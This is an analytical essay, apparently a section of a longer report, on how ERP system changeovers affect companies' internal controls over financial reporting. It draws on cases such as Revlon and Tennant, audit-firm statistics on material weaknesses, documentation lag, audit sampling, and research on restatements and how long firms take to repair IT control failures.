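- reconciling balance sheet accounts
- reviewing all manual journal entries, which accountants type straight into the ledger and which therefore bypass checks like the three-way match
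- making sure that staff who performed manual checks had complete and accurate data

This list is close to what the mechanisms above would predict. But Revlon reported the shortage of trained staff both in the US operations that the new system affected and in "various other operations across the Company". The weakness was therefore partly a general shortage of trained accounting staff at Revlon, and might have existed in a milder form without the new software.

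Revlon did extra work on its figures and concluded that the deficiencies had caused no material misstatement. Its auditor, KPMG, still issued an adverse opinion on its controls, because that opinion depends on what the controls could have missed. Revlon delayed its annual report to finish the assessment. Its shares fell sharply on the news, according to Bloomberg's *Revlon Tumbles After Warning Late Filing May Show Weakness*, and executives put the cost of fixing the SAP problem at about $54 million. Revlon also announced a 5.7 percent drop in quarterly sales that day, so the fall in its shares does not measure how much investors cared about controls.

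Tennant, a Minnesota company that makes floor-cleaning machines, had severe operational trouble but reported no material weakness. It began a multi-year ERP project in 2023 and went live in North America in the first week of November 2025. The switch disrupted order management, production scheduling and deliveries through November, and some effects lasted into 2026. Tennant (2026) estimated that the implementation cost it $0.91 per share in the fourth quarter, when it earned an adjusted $0.48, so it would otherwise have earned nearly three times as much. In the second quarter of 2026, its gross margin was 2.6 percentage points lower than a year before. The company listed ERP recovery costs among the main reasons in its results announcement, along with supply constraints and higher freight and tariff costs (01net, *Order Growth and Robotics Momentum Continued as Margin Recovery Progressed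 More Slowly*, 2026).

Yet in Tennant's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, management concluded that the company's controls were effective on December 31, 2025, about eight weeks after go-live. The company said it had modified some controls and added others to suit the new system.

The trouble may have been confined to taking and filling orders, while the accounting side recorded what happened correctly. Tennant may also have prepared its financial controls better than its production scheduling. Or eight weeks may have been too short a time to reveal a control weakness. A monthly reconciliation would have run only once or twice on the new system by the end of December. Revlon had more than ten months and still found its weakness only at the annual assessment. Tennant warned investors that its ability to maintain effective controls might suffer if it could not fully stabilize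 the system. Its report for 2026 will be a better test because it will cover a full year on the new software.

The third case, the British supermarket chain Asda, had months of supply chain disruption even though it had prepared for its new cloud-based ERP system, according to *Asda's supply chain woes bring lessons for IT project planning* (Saran, 2026) in the trade publication Computer Weekly. This case is the least informative about controls because Asda has no shares on a US exchange and so files no Section 404 report. The absence of a reported material weakness is therefore not evidence either way about its controls.

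Three cases are enough to show that one kind of trouble can occur without the other, but not how often this happens. All three became public because something went visibly wrong. A firm whose go-live was smooth for customers but bad for its accounts would be much harder to find, since it would have no lost sales to explain.

Some companies look for such hidden problems themselves. Haynes and Li (2016), in *Continuous Audit and Enterprise Resource Planning Systems*, studied accounting information specialists in several divisions of one energy conglomerate in Houston. After the ERP rollouts, the specialists ran anti-fraud audits using continuous auditing, in which software tests transactions throughout the year instead of auditors sampling them afterwards. This could catch, within days, a clerk who has too much access. But a case study of one conglomerate can't establish whether the practice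 reduced fraud or errors.

### Whether auditors notice

The public record also depends on what outside auditors recognize as a risk, and the research on this is discouraging, though old. *Are Financial Auditors Overconfident in Their Ability to Assess Risks* (Hunton, Wright and Wright, 2012; originally 2004) examined how auditors judge the risks of ERP systems. Krismiaji and Aryani, in *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning and Audit Committee on Accounting Information*, summarize it as finding that audit quality declined when clients implemented ERP, possibly because financial auditors did not fully recognize the risks. They also cite a 2007 paper by Brazel and Agoglia as evidence that auditors' risk assessment and testing may be inadequate for clients with ERP systems.

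One risk Hunton and colleagues identified is that processes depend on each other. When departments had separate systems, an auditor could examine supplier payments without examining the warehouse. In an ERP system, a mistake at the loading dock immediately becomes a mistake in the accounts, so an auditor used to separate systems may test the payments carefully and still miss where the error entered.

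Krismiaji and Aryani also describe interviews that Wright and Wright conducted with IT audit specialists in 2002. Of those interviewed, 31.8 percent had come across a client whose ERP system lacked adequate controls. The share of systems with poor controls could be much lower, because a specialist who had seen one such system among twenty clients would be included in the 31.8 percent. The sample was probably also small, as is usual for interview studies.

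Krismiaji and Aryani studied 78 companies in Indonesia in 2010 and 2011, half of them with ERP systems. Discretionary accruals were larger at the ERP firms by about 3.3 percent of total assets, a large difference given the sample average of 6.8 percent. They argue that ERP gives managers more control over accounting data while making audits and internal controls less effective. Their comparison does not separate firms in the middle of a changeover from firms that had used their systems for years, so it adds to the mixed evidence on earnings but offers little evidence about go-live.

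The interviews and the original version of Hunton and colleagues' paper both predate the first Section 404 audits, which require auditors to test IT general controls routinely. Auditors have probably improved since then. But if some still miss ERP risks, the filings understate how often changeovers damage controls, and so does any statistic based on them.

### Are technology implementations the leading cause of material weaknesses?

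KPMG's *The Future of SOX insights*, a web page on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, advertises a webcast on why technology implementations are "the number one cause" of material weaknesses. The page gives no data for this claim, but if it is true, the changeover would be the most important period to study.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports, in which 238 companies disclosed 507 material weaknesses. It sorts the weaknesses by theme, and a company can fall under several. None of the themes is technology implementation. Nearly all the companies had a documentation problem of some kind. The table lists four of the other themes and the ways each could arise with or without a new system.

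| Theme in KPMG's count | Share of companies with a weakness | How a changeover could cause it | How it could arise anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or underqualified accounting staff | 73% | The project takes the best accountants away from their usual work | The firm can't hire enough accountants |
| IT, software, security and access | 58% | Broad access granted during go-live week | Nobody removes the access of people who leave |
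| Journal entry controls | 15% | Staff correct migration errors by hand, without review | The same person prepares and approves entries |
| Late or inadequate reconciliations | 11% | Old and new balances don't agree | The accounting team is behind on its work |

Revlon's weakness would fit under staffing, journal entries and reconciliations, and the count would not include the company's new system. KPMG's claim is compatible with its count because the themes describe which controls failed, while an implementation is an event that may have made them fail.

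But the same argument would work for almost any event. A merger or a controller's resignation could also lead to staff shortages and late reconciliations. KPMG attributes the staffing figure to a shortage of new accountants, growing regulatory workloads and recently listed companies reaching their first auditor attestations. It attributes the rise in IT-related weaknesses, from 31 percent of companies in 2021 to 58 percent in 2025, partly to an increase in the number of systems these assessments cover. KPMG comes closest to the webcast's claim when it remarks that lean accounting teams in manufacturing and similar sectors are going through large ERP upgrades at the same time as many unusual transactions, but it gives no figure for this.

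PwC, another large audit firm, made a similar claim in a sponsored post on ISACA's website in 2023, naming ERP and cloud migrations as "major contributors" to material weaknesses. Its top five categories don't include migrations either, although they do include IT general controls and acquisitions. PwC was trying to explain a 73 percent rise in disclosed material weaknesses in 2022. Large ERP transformations seem an odd explanation for that rise, because PwC's data covered companies with revenue under $100 million.

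Both firms have seen many more changeovers than any academic, so their impressions deserve some weight. But they also sell help with this problem, and PwC's post ends by promoting a product for automating controls. A better test would be to read the filings of the 238 companies, count how many had recently installed a major system, and compare that share with the share among companies with clean reports. If the share were 20 percent in both groups, implementations would explain nothing. If it were 20 percent among the 238 and 5 percent among companies with clean reports, KPMG would have a strong case that implementations matter, though it would still need to make the same comparison for staff shortages and mergers before calling implementations the leading cause.

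### Testing the case against haste

Rushed adoption means putting a system into use before the firm has redesigned and tested its controls and trained its users. A quick project isn't necessarily rushed, and a three-year project can be rushed if the team skips the final round of tests to meet its deadline.

Any go-live that ends badly will look premature in hindsight, because someone will find a test that the team should have run. To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to judge readiness from records made before the go-live, without knowing how it turned out.

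The most useful evidence would come from comparing firms that kept their go-live date despite failed control tests with similar firms that postponed. Suppose two manufacturers each fail 12 of 60 control tests three weeks before go-live. One goes ahead and plans to fix the failures afterwards, while the other postpones for three months to fix them and test again. If, across many such pairs, auditors found more material weaknesses over the next two year-ends at the firms that went ahead, haste would be a good explanation.

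Even this comparison could mislead. Firms may postpone because their problems are worse than the test results suggest, which would make delay look useless. Or the firms that postpone may have more careful managers and would have had fewer weaknesses anyway, which would make delay look better than it is. Studying delays with outside causes, such as a software vendor's data center opening late, would help separate these effects. So would comparing sites within one company that all had to go live on the same date in different states of readiness.

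Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind, probably because companies keep test results and arguments about go-live dates private, while archival researchers work from public filings.

Revlon's annual report comes closest to direct evidence of haste. Two of the deficiencies it lists, poor risk assessment and a shortage of trained staff, nearly define rushed adoption. The company's repair plan also included better "review and sign-off procedures for IT implementations", which suggests that someone had approved a system that was not ready. But a firm could have the same problems after an unhurried project with a badly designed test plan.

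Revlon also moved to a new organizational structure on January 1, 2018, about a month before the go-live, while it was still integrating Elizabeth Arden, a beauty company it had acquired. Its staff may have been overstretched whatever the launch date. A later date might have helped by separating these changes, or it might have pushed the launch into another busy period.

The Tennant and Asda cases are slight evidence that haste is not a complete explanation. Tennant's project had run for about two years before the North American launch, and Asda had prepared for its system, yet both had months of disruption. The firms may still have been unready at launch, because a long project can end in a rush. Their known problems were also in operations, so the cases provide little evidence about whether more preparation protects financial controls.

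The advisers do blame time pressure. Grant Thornton writes that when project deadlines loom, risk and controls can slip down the list of priorities. This is believable, because work on controls is easy to postpone. A factory that can't print shipping labels will stop the launch, but an untested match setting won't cause visible trouble that week. Still, this is a professional judgment without figures behind it.

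Sambhara's Georgia State dissertation follows firms over several years, but it can't settle the matter either, because it tracks only the share of sites with an accounting system. A firm that took five years to reach 80 percent would look the same, once it got there, as one that took five months. One of the dissertation's findings also complicates any future study of haste. In a sample of 883 firms from 2004 to 2008, those with weak internal controls gave accounting systems priority over other enterprise software as their information risk (the likelihood that investors were getting poor financial information) rose.

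Firms whose controls were already weak may well be under more pressure to go live quickly, since they have a problem to fix, and they would be more likely to report material weaknesses at any speed. A study that compared fast and slow projects without accounting for earlier controls would attribute the effects of both haste and weak controls to haste alone.

Delay also means that staff must keep the old system running while they prepare the new one, contractors stay on the payroll, and cleaned data goes out of date. The extra work falls on the same accountants who operate the controls. A three-month delay would probably be worth it if the firm used the time to repair failed tests, but waiting without doing so might leave staff more tired and the match still untested.

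Haste probably weakens controls, though how much is unknown. Some failures, such as a match that nobody tested, are hard to explain unless someone skipped a step. There is better evidence that a shortage of capable staff weakens controls. Revlon named it as a cause, KPMG found it in 73 percent of the companies in its count, and Sambhara's results for firms with weak accounting staff also support this. If staffing is the main constraint, delaying the go-live date will help only if the firm uses the time to hire and train people.

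## Documentation that falls behind the system

A firm that postpones work on controls to meet its go-live date may also postpone the paperwork. Documentation lag is the period when a firm's written procedures and evidence of control do not match how the process now runs. The term covers three different problems.

Suppose the manufacturer that buys steel brackets went live on March 1. The new system lets suppliers change their own bank details online, and a clerk phones each supplier to confirm the change, but the firm has no written procedure for these calls. Another procedure is outdated, because the purchasing manual still requires a supervisor to compare every large invoice with the delivery note, a task that the project team cut. The firm is also missing evidence, because a reviewer checks each new price against the contract but the new system keeps no record of her check.

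One person could write the missing procedure and correct the outdated one in a week, even months late. But the firm can't go back and create genuine evidence of a check in March. It can only start keeping records and wait until the auditor has enough of them to test.

Inadequate documentation of internal control can count as a deficiency by itself. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses* lists it among possible design flaws, drawing on a US auditing standard for organizations outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction.

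The lag may also recur long after go-live. In *Securing Modern ERP*, slides from the accounting and advisory firm Forvis Mazars, Sady (2026) recalls older projects in which teams documented controls only after freezing the system's settings. Sady warns that with cloud software, the vendor's updates keep arriving while approvals and testing evidence fall behind. Sady advises on ERP controls for a living and gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound. If the software changes every three months and a firm takes two months to update its manual, the manual would be out of date for most of the year.

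### Why missing evidence counts against a control

The reviewer at the firm that buys the brackets used to sign a paper form for each price change. After go-live, she compares the price on her screen with the contract and confirms it to the buyer by chat. The firm deletes chat messages after 60 days. On May 1, the firm changes the system so that she has to record each check.

The following January, the auditor picks 60 of the year's price changes and finds two, both from March, with no record of a check. The reviewer correctly remembers checking both, but an employee's word is not enough, so the auditor compares the two prices with the contracts. Both match, but that doesn't prove anyone checked them at the time.

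Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, an auditor who cannot test an item should ordinarily count it as a deviation, a case in which the company did not follow the control. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires this outright. The two checks that ran without leaving a record therefore count as deviations, as if they had never happened.

Two deviations can be enough to fail the control. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor tolerates a deviation rate of up to 5 percent and tests a sample of 60. If there are no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5 percent. With two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is unacceptable, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent.

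A sample can understate the true deviation rate by chance. If the true rate were 5 percent, a random sample of 60 would contain no deviations only about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), but it would contain two or fewer about 42 percent of the time. A sample with two deviations is therefore weak evidence that the control works, and the PCAOB lets auditors conclude that a control is ineffective on less evidence than they need to conclude that it is effective.

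Accounts can be correct even when evidence of a control is missing. The PCAOB acknowledges in its sampling standard that a payment with no sign of approval may still be properly authorized, and that deviations from a control normally outnumber the errors they cause. Auditors can judge a control effective despite a few deviations. At a small company with less formal records, they may combine questioning staff with watching them work or repeating the control.

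The Center for Audit Quality (2019) advises that checking for a sign-off gives little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor needs to see how the reviewer looked for differences and what she concluded about them. A paper form might have had the contract attached and the reviewer's questions in the margin, while an "approve" button in an ERP system records who clicked it and when. A firm that moves from paper to ERP could therefore have a complete log of approvals but less evidence that its reviews were effective.

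### A cause that nearly every company shares

In its 2025 study, KPMG found that 98 percent of companies with material weaknesses (about 233 of 238) had missing documentation, policies or procedures as a root cause. The share was 82 percent in 2023 and between 98 and 100 percent in the other four years from 2021 to 2025. KPMG doesn't explain the dip, but a change in how the weaknesses were classified seems more likely than one company in six improving its paperwork for a single year.

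The category covers much more than documentation. KPMG took its data from Audit Analytics, a research database that codes company filings, and KPMG's label is almost identical to one of the database's own. Whalen and Manyak (2020) define that category for Audit Analytics in *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Besides inadequate documentation, it includes failures to apply accounting rules, problems with the year-end close, poor procedures over journal entries and "other common procedural failures". Revlon's unreviewed journal entries would probably qualify even if its manuals had been perfect. Whalen and Manyak call the category "generic" and leave it out of their rankings of control problems.

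Keohane (2023), in *Repeat adverse ICFR assessments*, found the same category in 98 percent of the reports from companies whose controls were ineffective two or more years running, between 2004 and 2022. The share is so high and steady that the category can't help separate system changes from other causes. Only about five of KPMG's 238 companies had no documentation problem. Suppose 48 of the 238 had recently installed a major system, and all five were among the 190 that kept their old software. The share with documentation problems would then be 100 percent for companies with new systems and 97 percent for the rest. That is the largest gap possible in that direction, and three points could easily be chance.

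Comparing companies with weaknesses to companies without them would be more useful, but the database doesn't allow it. According to Ideagen Audit Analytics' *Assigning taxonomy codes in the Controls databases*, analysts give no weakness codes to companies that report effective controls. Many of those companies may have manuals that are just as out of date. KPMG's figure of 73 percent for staff shortages also lacks this comparison, though a share further from 100 percent leaves more room for differences between groups.

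KPMG, like Deloitte and the other large audit firms, sells controls work, so it has a reason to publish a number that makes nearly every troubled company look short of documentation. But because the underlying codes come from Audit Analytics, the breadth of the category is a bigger problem than KPMG's commercial interest.

Documentation makes up a much smaller share in narrower counts. Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007), in *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control*, read the filings of 109 companies, most of them for fiscal 2004, and assigned each of 254 IT weaknesses to one category, based on its most important element. Only 18, or 7 percent, went under documentation, compared with 72 under access controls. The figure is far below KPMG's 98 percent partly because the 2007 study counted individual IT weaknesses, while KPMG counted companies with weaknesses of any kind.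 The sorting rule also contributes to the gap, because the 2007 study could put a failure to document who approved program changes under change management, while Audit Analytics can give one weakness several codes.

The 18 weaknesses are closer to documentation lag than anything in KPMG's total. Companies lacked documentation of key processes, system use, access privileges, program changes and disaster recovery, among other things. Most didn't describe a remedy, and those that did were all completing or updating their documents. That would fix missing and outdated procedures but not missing evidence.

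Boritz, Hayes and Lim (2013), in *A content analysis of auditors' reports on IT internal control weaknesses*, used software to search auditors' reports from 2004 to 2009 for the terms auditors use for IT weaknesses. Of 14 categories of weakness, access again ranked first, policies seventh and documentation eighth. Documentation ranks near the middle in both studies, but neither separates companies with new systems from the rest or measures how long a problem lasted.

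### What ERP research covers after go-live

Research on controls after an ERP implementation mostly concerns which controls a firm should have. In *A Study of ITG Mechanism in Post-Implementation Phase of an ERP System*, Chang, Wang and Li (2016) compiled a list of controls from 56 papers published between 1998 and 2014 and organized it around COBIT 5, ISACA's framework for governing IT. They then revised the list with the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel of experts, usually over several rounds, and show them the group's answers until their views settle. The final list has 45 control items in 12 groups and is intended to help auditors inspect a system that is already running.

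A Delphi study can establish what experts agree on, but not that firms with more of the 45 items have fewer errors. Chang and colleagues left the link between their framework and results for later work. The earlier *Internal Control Framework for a Compliant ERP System* lists 37 items, also in 12 groups, and uses a case study to test whether the framework is workable. *Post-implementation evaluation of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems* (2024) examines internal auditors' satisfaction with the software and the benefits they perceive. An auditor could use either list to find an outdated procedure, but none of this work includes data on how long firms take to correct one.

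One company's account suggests that a firm can avoid much of the lag by documenting controls as it installs the system. The unnamed retail conglomerate in ISACA's article, which automated its reports of segregation-of-duties violations, also wrote down the design of each automated control while it was installing its cloud ERP system. It agreed on documentation standards with its outside auditor and shared the documents throughout the project. The company met its audit deadline, and its audit fee fell from the second year onward because the auditor could rely on the controls instead of testing more transactions. The article's author works in IT audit at KPMG, the article gives no amounts, and a single success can't show what would have happened without the early documentation. Still, the lower fee is a reason to document early, since an auditor who can't rely on a control has to do other work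 and charge for it.

### How to measure the lag

No archival study appears to have measured documentation lag directly. The 2007 and 2013 studies of IT weaknesses come closest, and they count problems without timing them.

Inside a company, the measurement would be fairly simple, because an ERP system logs changes to its settings and most firms keep dated versions of their manuals. For the bracket buyer, a researcher could record three lags:

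| Kind of lag | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing procedure | March 1: suppliers can change their bank details online | April 10: the firm issues instructions for the confirming calls | 40 days |
| Outdated procedure | March 1: the match replaces the supervisor's check | June 15: the firm corrects the purchasing manual | 106 days |
| Missing evidence | March 1: the paper price form disappears | May 1: the system starts recording each check | 61 days |

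The amount of money spent through a process while its manual is wrong matters more than the number of days. The firm buys $200 million of raw materials a year, so it would spend about $58 million on them during the 106 days when its manual was wrong. The same delay in a process that handles $400,000 of office supplies would hardly matter.

Some firms would still have an outdated manual when the study ended. Leaving them out would make the lag look shorter than it is, since these are the slowest firms. Medical researchers usually use survival analysis to account for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and it would work here too. It treats a firm that hasn't caught up after 400 days as having a lag of at least 400 days.

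Companies have little reason to hand over these records, so a study of many firms would probably have to use public filings. It could compare firms by how long before fiscal year-end they went live. The auditor judges controls as of year-end and needs a sample of evidence, so a firm with a December year-end that takes four months to start keeping records may pass if it went live in March and fail if it went live in November.

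Suppose that missing evidence led to a material weakness at 12 percent of firms that went live in the last three months of their fiscal year, 7 percent of those that did so three to six months before year-end, and 4 percent of those that did so earlier. If the rate were also 4 percent among firms with no new system, this would suggest that most firms catch up on documentation within about six months of going live.

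The researcher would have to read the text of the disclosed weaknesses, because the database's documentation code groups the three kinds of lag with many other problems. The code definitions have also changed over the years, which is another reason to work from the text. Ideagen Audit Analytics gives subscribers the full text of the disclosures.

The results could still mislead because firms choose their go-live dates. Those that accept a date just before year-end may be in the greatest hurry, which would make the effects of haste and lag hard to separate. The filings would also omit any lag too mild to cause a material weakness and any new system that a company judged too minor to disclose.

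Auditors' strictness also changes over time. Whalen and Manyak report that the share of auditor attestations finding ineffective controls fell to 3.5 percent for fiscal 2010 and rose to 6.7 percent for 2016. They attribute the rise at least partly to PCAOB inspectors, who had begun checking whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. Companies' documentation may not have worsened over those six years, so a study of documentation lag would have to compare firms within the same year.

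Audit firms hold the best data on how far documentation lags behind the system. Their working papers list the items sampled for each control and how many had no evidence, so a firm could compare the same control at the same client before and after go-live. With enough clients, it could measure the lag without waiting for any of them to report a material weakness.

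## Restatements, repair time and cost after an IT control failure

A changeover can leave a firm with wrong access rights, untested settings and controls that nobody can prove were running. If the gap is serious enough, the firm has to report a material weakness in its information systems, known as an IT material weakness. Researchers have found that firms reporting one had more accounting errors, less accurate profit forecasts, slower repairs, audit fees that stayed high for longer and more departures among top executives than firms that reported other weaknesses or none. Most of these studies do not separate firms with new software from firms that had run the same systems for years, so they apply to a changeover only when it leads to a reported weakness.

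### What companies report as an IT weakness

The filings that Hermanson and colleagues quote show how varied the 254 IT weaknesses in their count were.

| Type | Number | Example or typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 72 | Staff at Computer Network Technology could open the inventory accounts and make wrong entries |
| Program changes | 32 | Companies had weak controls over who authorized and tested changes |
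| Documentation | 18 | Companies had no written account of key processes or access rights |
| Spreadsheets | 16 | Companies did not check calculations or prevent unauthorized edits |
| Disaster recovery | 15 | IPIX kept no month-end or year-end copies of its accounting data |
| Segregation of duties | 15 | Some staff at Zoltek could create and process purchases, payroll and sales without independent approval |
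| Application controls | 7 | The ledger at Warwick Valley Telephone let users post entries to periods already closed |
| Other | 79 | |

These weaknesses differ greatly in how likely they are to cause errors in the accounts. At Computer Network Technology, the open access contributed to material misstatements in the interim and annual figures. Warwick Valley Telephone's weakness led to no audit adjustments. IPIX's missing backups might never have caused an error, though a crash could have left the company unable to rebuild its records. A study that counts each of these as one IT weakness groups harmful weaknesses with mostly harmless ones.

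User access is still the most common problem. In KPMG's 2025 study, system problems were concentrated in IT general controls, and the vast majority of affected companies had failed to manage user access, for example by leaving accounts open after employees left.

The companies in the 2007 study were fairly small, even though Section 404 did not yet apply to the smallest public companies. Their median revenue was about $180 million and their median loss was about $1.5 million. They also had problems outside IT, reporting an average of 4.75 material weaknesses, of which 2.33 concerned IT.

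### More misstated accounts

Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, studied 490 firms that reported material weaknesses in the first year of Section 404. They classified each weakness by component of the COSO framework and by whether it was related to IT. Firms with weaknesses in more of the five components had more misstated accounts. Firms with an IT-related weakness reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than firms whose weaknesses were all unrelated to IT. Klamm and Watson concluded that weak IT controls do damage throughout a firm, especially when they affect the control environment, risk assessment or monitoring.

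This is what one would expect, since a failure in the IT general controls can undermine every automated check on the system.

But part of this result could arise because firms with more weaknesses are more likely to have at least one that concerns IT. Suppose each material weakness has a 10 percent chance of concerning IT. A firm with one weakness then has a 10 percent chance of being in the IT group, and a firm with five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5). The IT group would have more weaknesses on average, and probably more misstated accounts, even if IT weaknesses were no worse than any others. A fairer test would compare firms that have the same number of weaknesses, with and without an IT weakness among them.

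Kim, Richardson and Watson (2018) concluded in their research review, *IT does matter*, that IT weaknesses are associated with more later restatements than other weaknesses are, and with lower earnings quality. Richardson and Watson also co-wrote several of the studies in this section, so the review is not a fully independent check on them.

There is some evidence that repairing controls helps. Olbrich (2025), in *The Effect of Changes in Internal Control Systems on Audit Risk*, a thesis at the University of Munich, used 450 observations and found that firms that had repaired their control weaknesses were less likely to restate. The sample is small, given how uncommon restatements are, and the result covers all kinds of control weakness, not only those in IT. Firms that manage to repair their controls may also be better run in general.

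### Most restatements come without a warning

Congress intended Section 404 partly as an early warning, but firms with weak controls usually do not report the weakness before they restate their accounts. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied firms that had restated and whose controls had been weak while the accounts were wrong. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness when they filed the original accounts. The rest, and their auditors, had reported that controls were effective. The proportion that reported a weakness also declined over time.

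The same two researchers later joined Biyu Wu to study 659 firms that restated between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's press release on the study, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of the firms had reported a weakness before restating. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged a weakness once they restated. About 30 percent of the 448 firms that acknowledged a weakness had therefore warned investors before restating, which is close to the earlier figure.

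*Restated financial statements and type of internal control disclosures*, by Weisenfeld, Seshi and Ruf, gives a more favorable figure of 58 percent. That is the share of restatements in which the company disclosed a material weakness when it corrected its accounts, so it doesn't measure how often companies had warned of one beforehand. The paper draws on the amended annual reports for 92 restatements from 2004 to 2006. Of these, 53 came with a disclosed material weakness, 10 with a lesser deficiency and 29 with a statement that controls were effective.

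Companies that made the same accounting mistake reached different conclusions about their controls. In early 2005, Pep Boys, Siebel Systems and Starbucks restated their accounts to correct errors in lease accounting. The correction cut retained earnings (the profits a company has kept over the years) by 8 percent at Pep Boys, 2 percent at Siebel and 1 percent at Starbucks. Starbucks reported a material weakness and Siebel a significant deficiency, while Pep Boys, with the largest error, concluded that its disclosure controls were effective. Deloitte audited both Pep Boys and Starbucks, so a difference between audit firms can't explain why those two companies reached different conclusions.

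Practice then became stricter, and the share of restatements that came with a material weakness rose from 57 percent in 2005 to 71 percent in 2006. Weisenfeld and Seshi (2014), in *Types of internal control disclosures*, followed the same companies through 2012 and found that all of their later restatements came with one.

These gaps affect any study of what follows an IT weakness, because researchers can only study the weaknesses that firms report. A firm whose payables clerks have far too much access, and whose auditor misses it, goes into the comparison group as healthy. If it later restates its accounts, it raises the healthy group's restatement rate, and the study understates the difference between the two groups.

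There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Rice and Weber found that firms were more likely to report an existing weakness if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting problems, or had recently changed auditors or managers. Larger firms, firms that needed outside capital and clients of the biggest audit firms were less likely to report one. The firms that report are thus a troubled group under close scrutiny, and they would probably have more restatements whatever the state of their IT. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

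### Less accurate forecasts

A firm's managers and accountants use the same system, so a fault in the system can mislead managers before it misleads investors. Li, Peters and colleagues tested this with managers' forecasts of annual earnings in *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (2010), a conference paper published in a journal in 2012. The sample has 3,025 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 2004 to 2006, of which 40 had IT weaknesses, 277 had other material weaknesses and 2,708 had none.

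The forecast error is the gap between forecast and actual earnings per share, in either direction, divided by the share price at the start of the period. It averaged 0.041 for firms with IT weaknesses, 0.016 for firms with other weaknesses and 0.009 for firms with none. For a $20 share, those are misses of 82 cents, 32 cents and 18 cents.

Some firms are harder to forecast, so the paper's main regression adjusts for size, losses, cash flow volatility, how far ahead managers were forecasting and several other traits. After these adjustments, an IT weakness was still associated with an extra forecast error of 0.025, or 50 cents on the $20 share, compared with 0.004, or 8 cents, for other weaknesses. The measured traits explained only about a fifth of the original gap between the IT group and the firms without weaknesses.

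Among IT weaknesses, those in data processing had the strongest link with forecast errors. Weaknesses in access and security had a weaker link that was only marginally significant. Oddly, weaknesses in how firms structured and used their systems were linked to smaller errors. With 40 firm-years split among overlapping types, I doubt the smaller estimates are reliable.

The sample shrank from 11,528 firm-years to 3,025 because the analysis needed data such as a published forecast. Firms in serious trouble often stop giving forecasts, so the 40 cases of IT weakness may well be milder than is typical.

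### How long repair takes

Remediation is the accounting term for repairing a control, and it includes testing to show that the control now works. When the energy company Dynegy reported a material weakness in its tax accounting in 2006, it cautioned that it could not consider the weakness fixed until the new controls had run effectively for long enough.

For the manufacturer that buys steel brackets, repair time would depend on the weakness. In October it finds that nobody reviews price changes and that 40 employees can both create suppliers and enter invoices. It can appoint a price reviewer the same week, and by the end of December the auditor may have enough records to test. The access problem takes longer to fix because the firm has to list what each role allows, split the roles that allow too much, test the new ones on a copy of the system, and find other people to do the work the 40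 employees can no longer do. If that takes until May, the weakness will appear in the annual report.

Kim and colleagues conclude that IT weaknesses take longer to repair than others, and explain that firms need more time to plan, rewrite and install changes to a system. *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality* (Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues, 2012) found that repair rates varied by type of weakness. In Weisenfeld and Seshi's summary of the results, the slow types included IT, but also segregation of duties, account reconciliations, taxes, revenue and inventory. Slow repair is therefore common to several areas, most of which a firm could have trouble with on any software.

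Bedard and colleagues also found that firms that left a weakness unrepaired for two years had larger discretionary accruals, regardless of the type of weakness.

Klamm, Kobelsky and Watson (2012) found in *Determinants of the Persistence of Internal Control Weaknesses* that firms with more weaknesses in one report also had more in later ones, whether or not the weaknesses concerned IT. Problems with senior management, training and the IT control environment most strongly predicted later weaknesses. Lower profits, a complex business and a smaller audit firm also predicted more of them. A firm can narrow an access role in a few months, but it will probably need much longer to train its staff or change how its leaders treat controls.

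The best recent figures on repeat weaknesses cover all types, not only IT. KPMG found that 740 companies reported a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, and that 269 of them (36 percent) did so in more than one year. Of those 269, 157 reported weaknesses in two years, 76 in three, 27 in four and 9 in all five. If each company is counted once for every year it reported a weakness, the repeaters make up about 60 percent of the total (695 of 1,166).

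The 36 percent only roughly measures failed or slow repair. A company that first reported a weakness in 2025 had no chance to repeat it within the study, so the share that will eventually repeat is higher. But a company that reported an inventory problem in 2021 and a tax problem in 2024 counts as a repeater even if it fixed the first one quickly.

Weisenfeld and Seshi followed individual companies for longer. Of the 31 that reported weaknesses between 2005 and 2012, 14 reported them over several years. Repair took two years at six of these companies, three years at five, and at least five years at the other three. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but the histories show what a long repair involves.

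Flowserve, which makes pumps and valves, restated its accounts in April 2004 and reported weaknesses in its computer systems, inventory, reconciliations and manual journal entries. It restated again in its 2004 annual report and had still not established proper policies for IT general controls. Its 2005 report listed new weaknesses in controls over stock-based pay and debt, and its planned repairs included installing or upgrading ERP systems at its main locations. Flowserve first reported effective controls for 2006.

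Other companies, like Flowserve, have treated new software as a repair. Hermanson and colleagues list new ERP systems among the remedies that companies chose for access weaknesses. A firm that does this takes on the risks of another changeover while its controls are weak, but it may still be the right choice. Haislip, Masli and colleagues (2016), in *Repairing Organizational Legitimacy Following Information Technology (IT) Material Weaknesses*, found that firms repaired IT weaknesses sooner when they upgraded their financial reporting system. But firms that could afford an upgrade may also have had more money and staff for the rest of the repair.

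Companies that declared a control weakness fixed in less than a year were significantly more likely to turn out not to have fixed it, according to research by Andrew Imdieke described in the Mendoza College of Business's *Time is on management's side, study shows*. Imdieke, an accounting professor at the college, used to run internal audit at the bookseller Borders. He had seen other companies report a weakness in inventory, declare it fixed and then restate their inventory a year later. He examined filings from 2004 to 2018 for companies that reported a weakness one year and none the next, and traced when each first disclosed the problem and what it did about it. The number of repair steps also mattered, which Imdieke takes as a sign of how seriously a company treated the problem.

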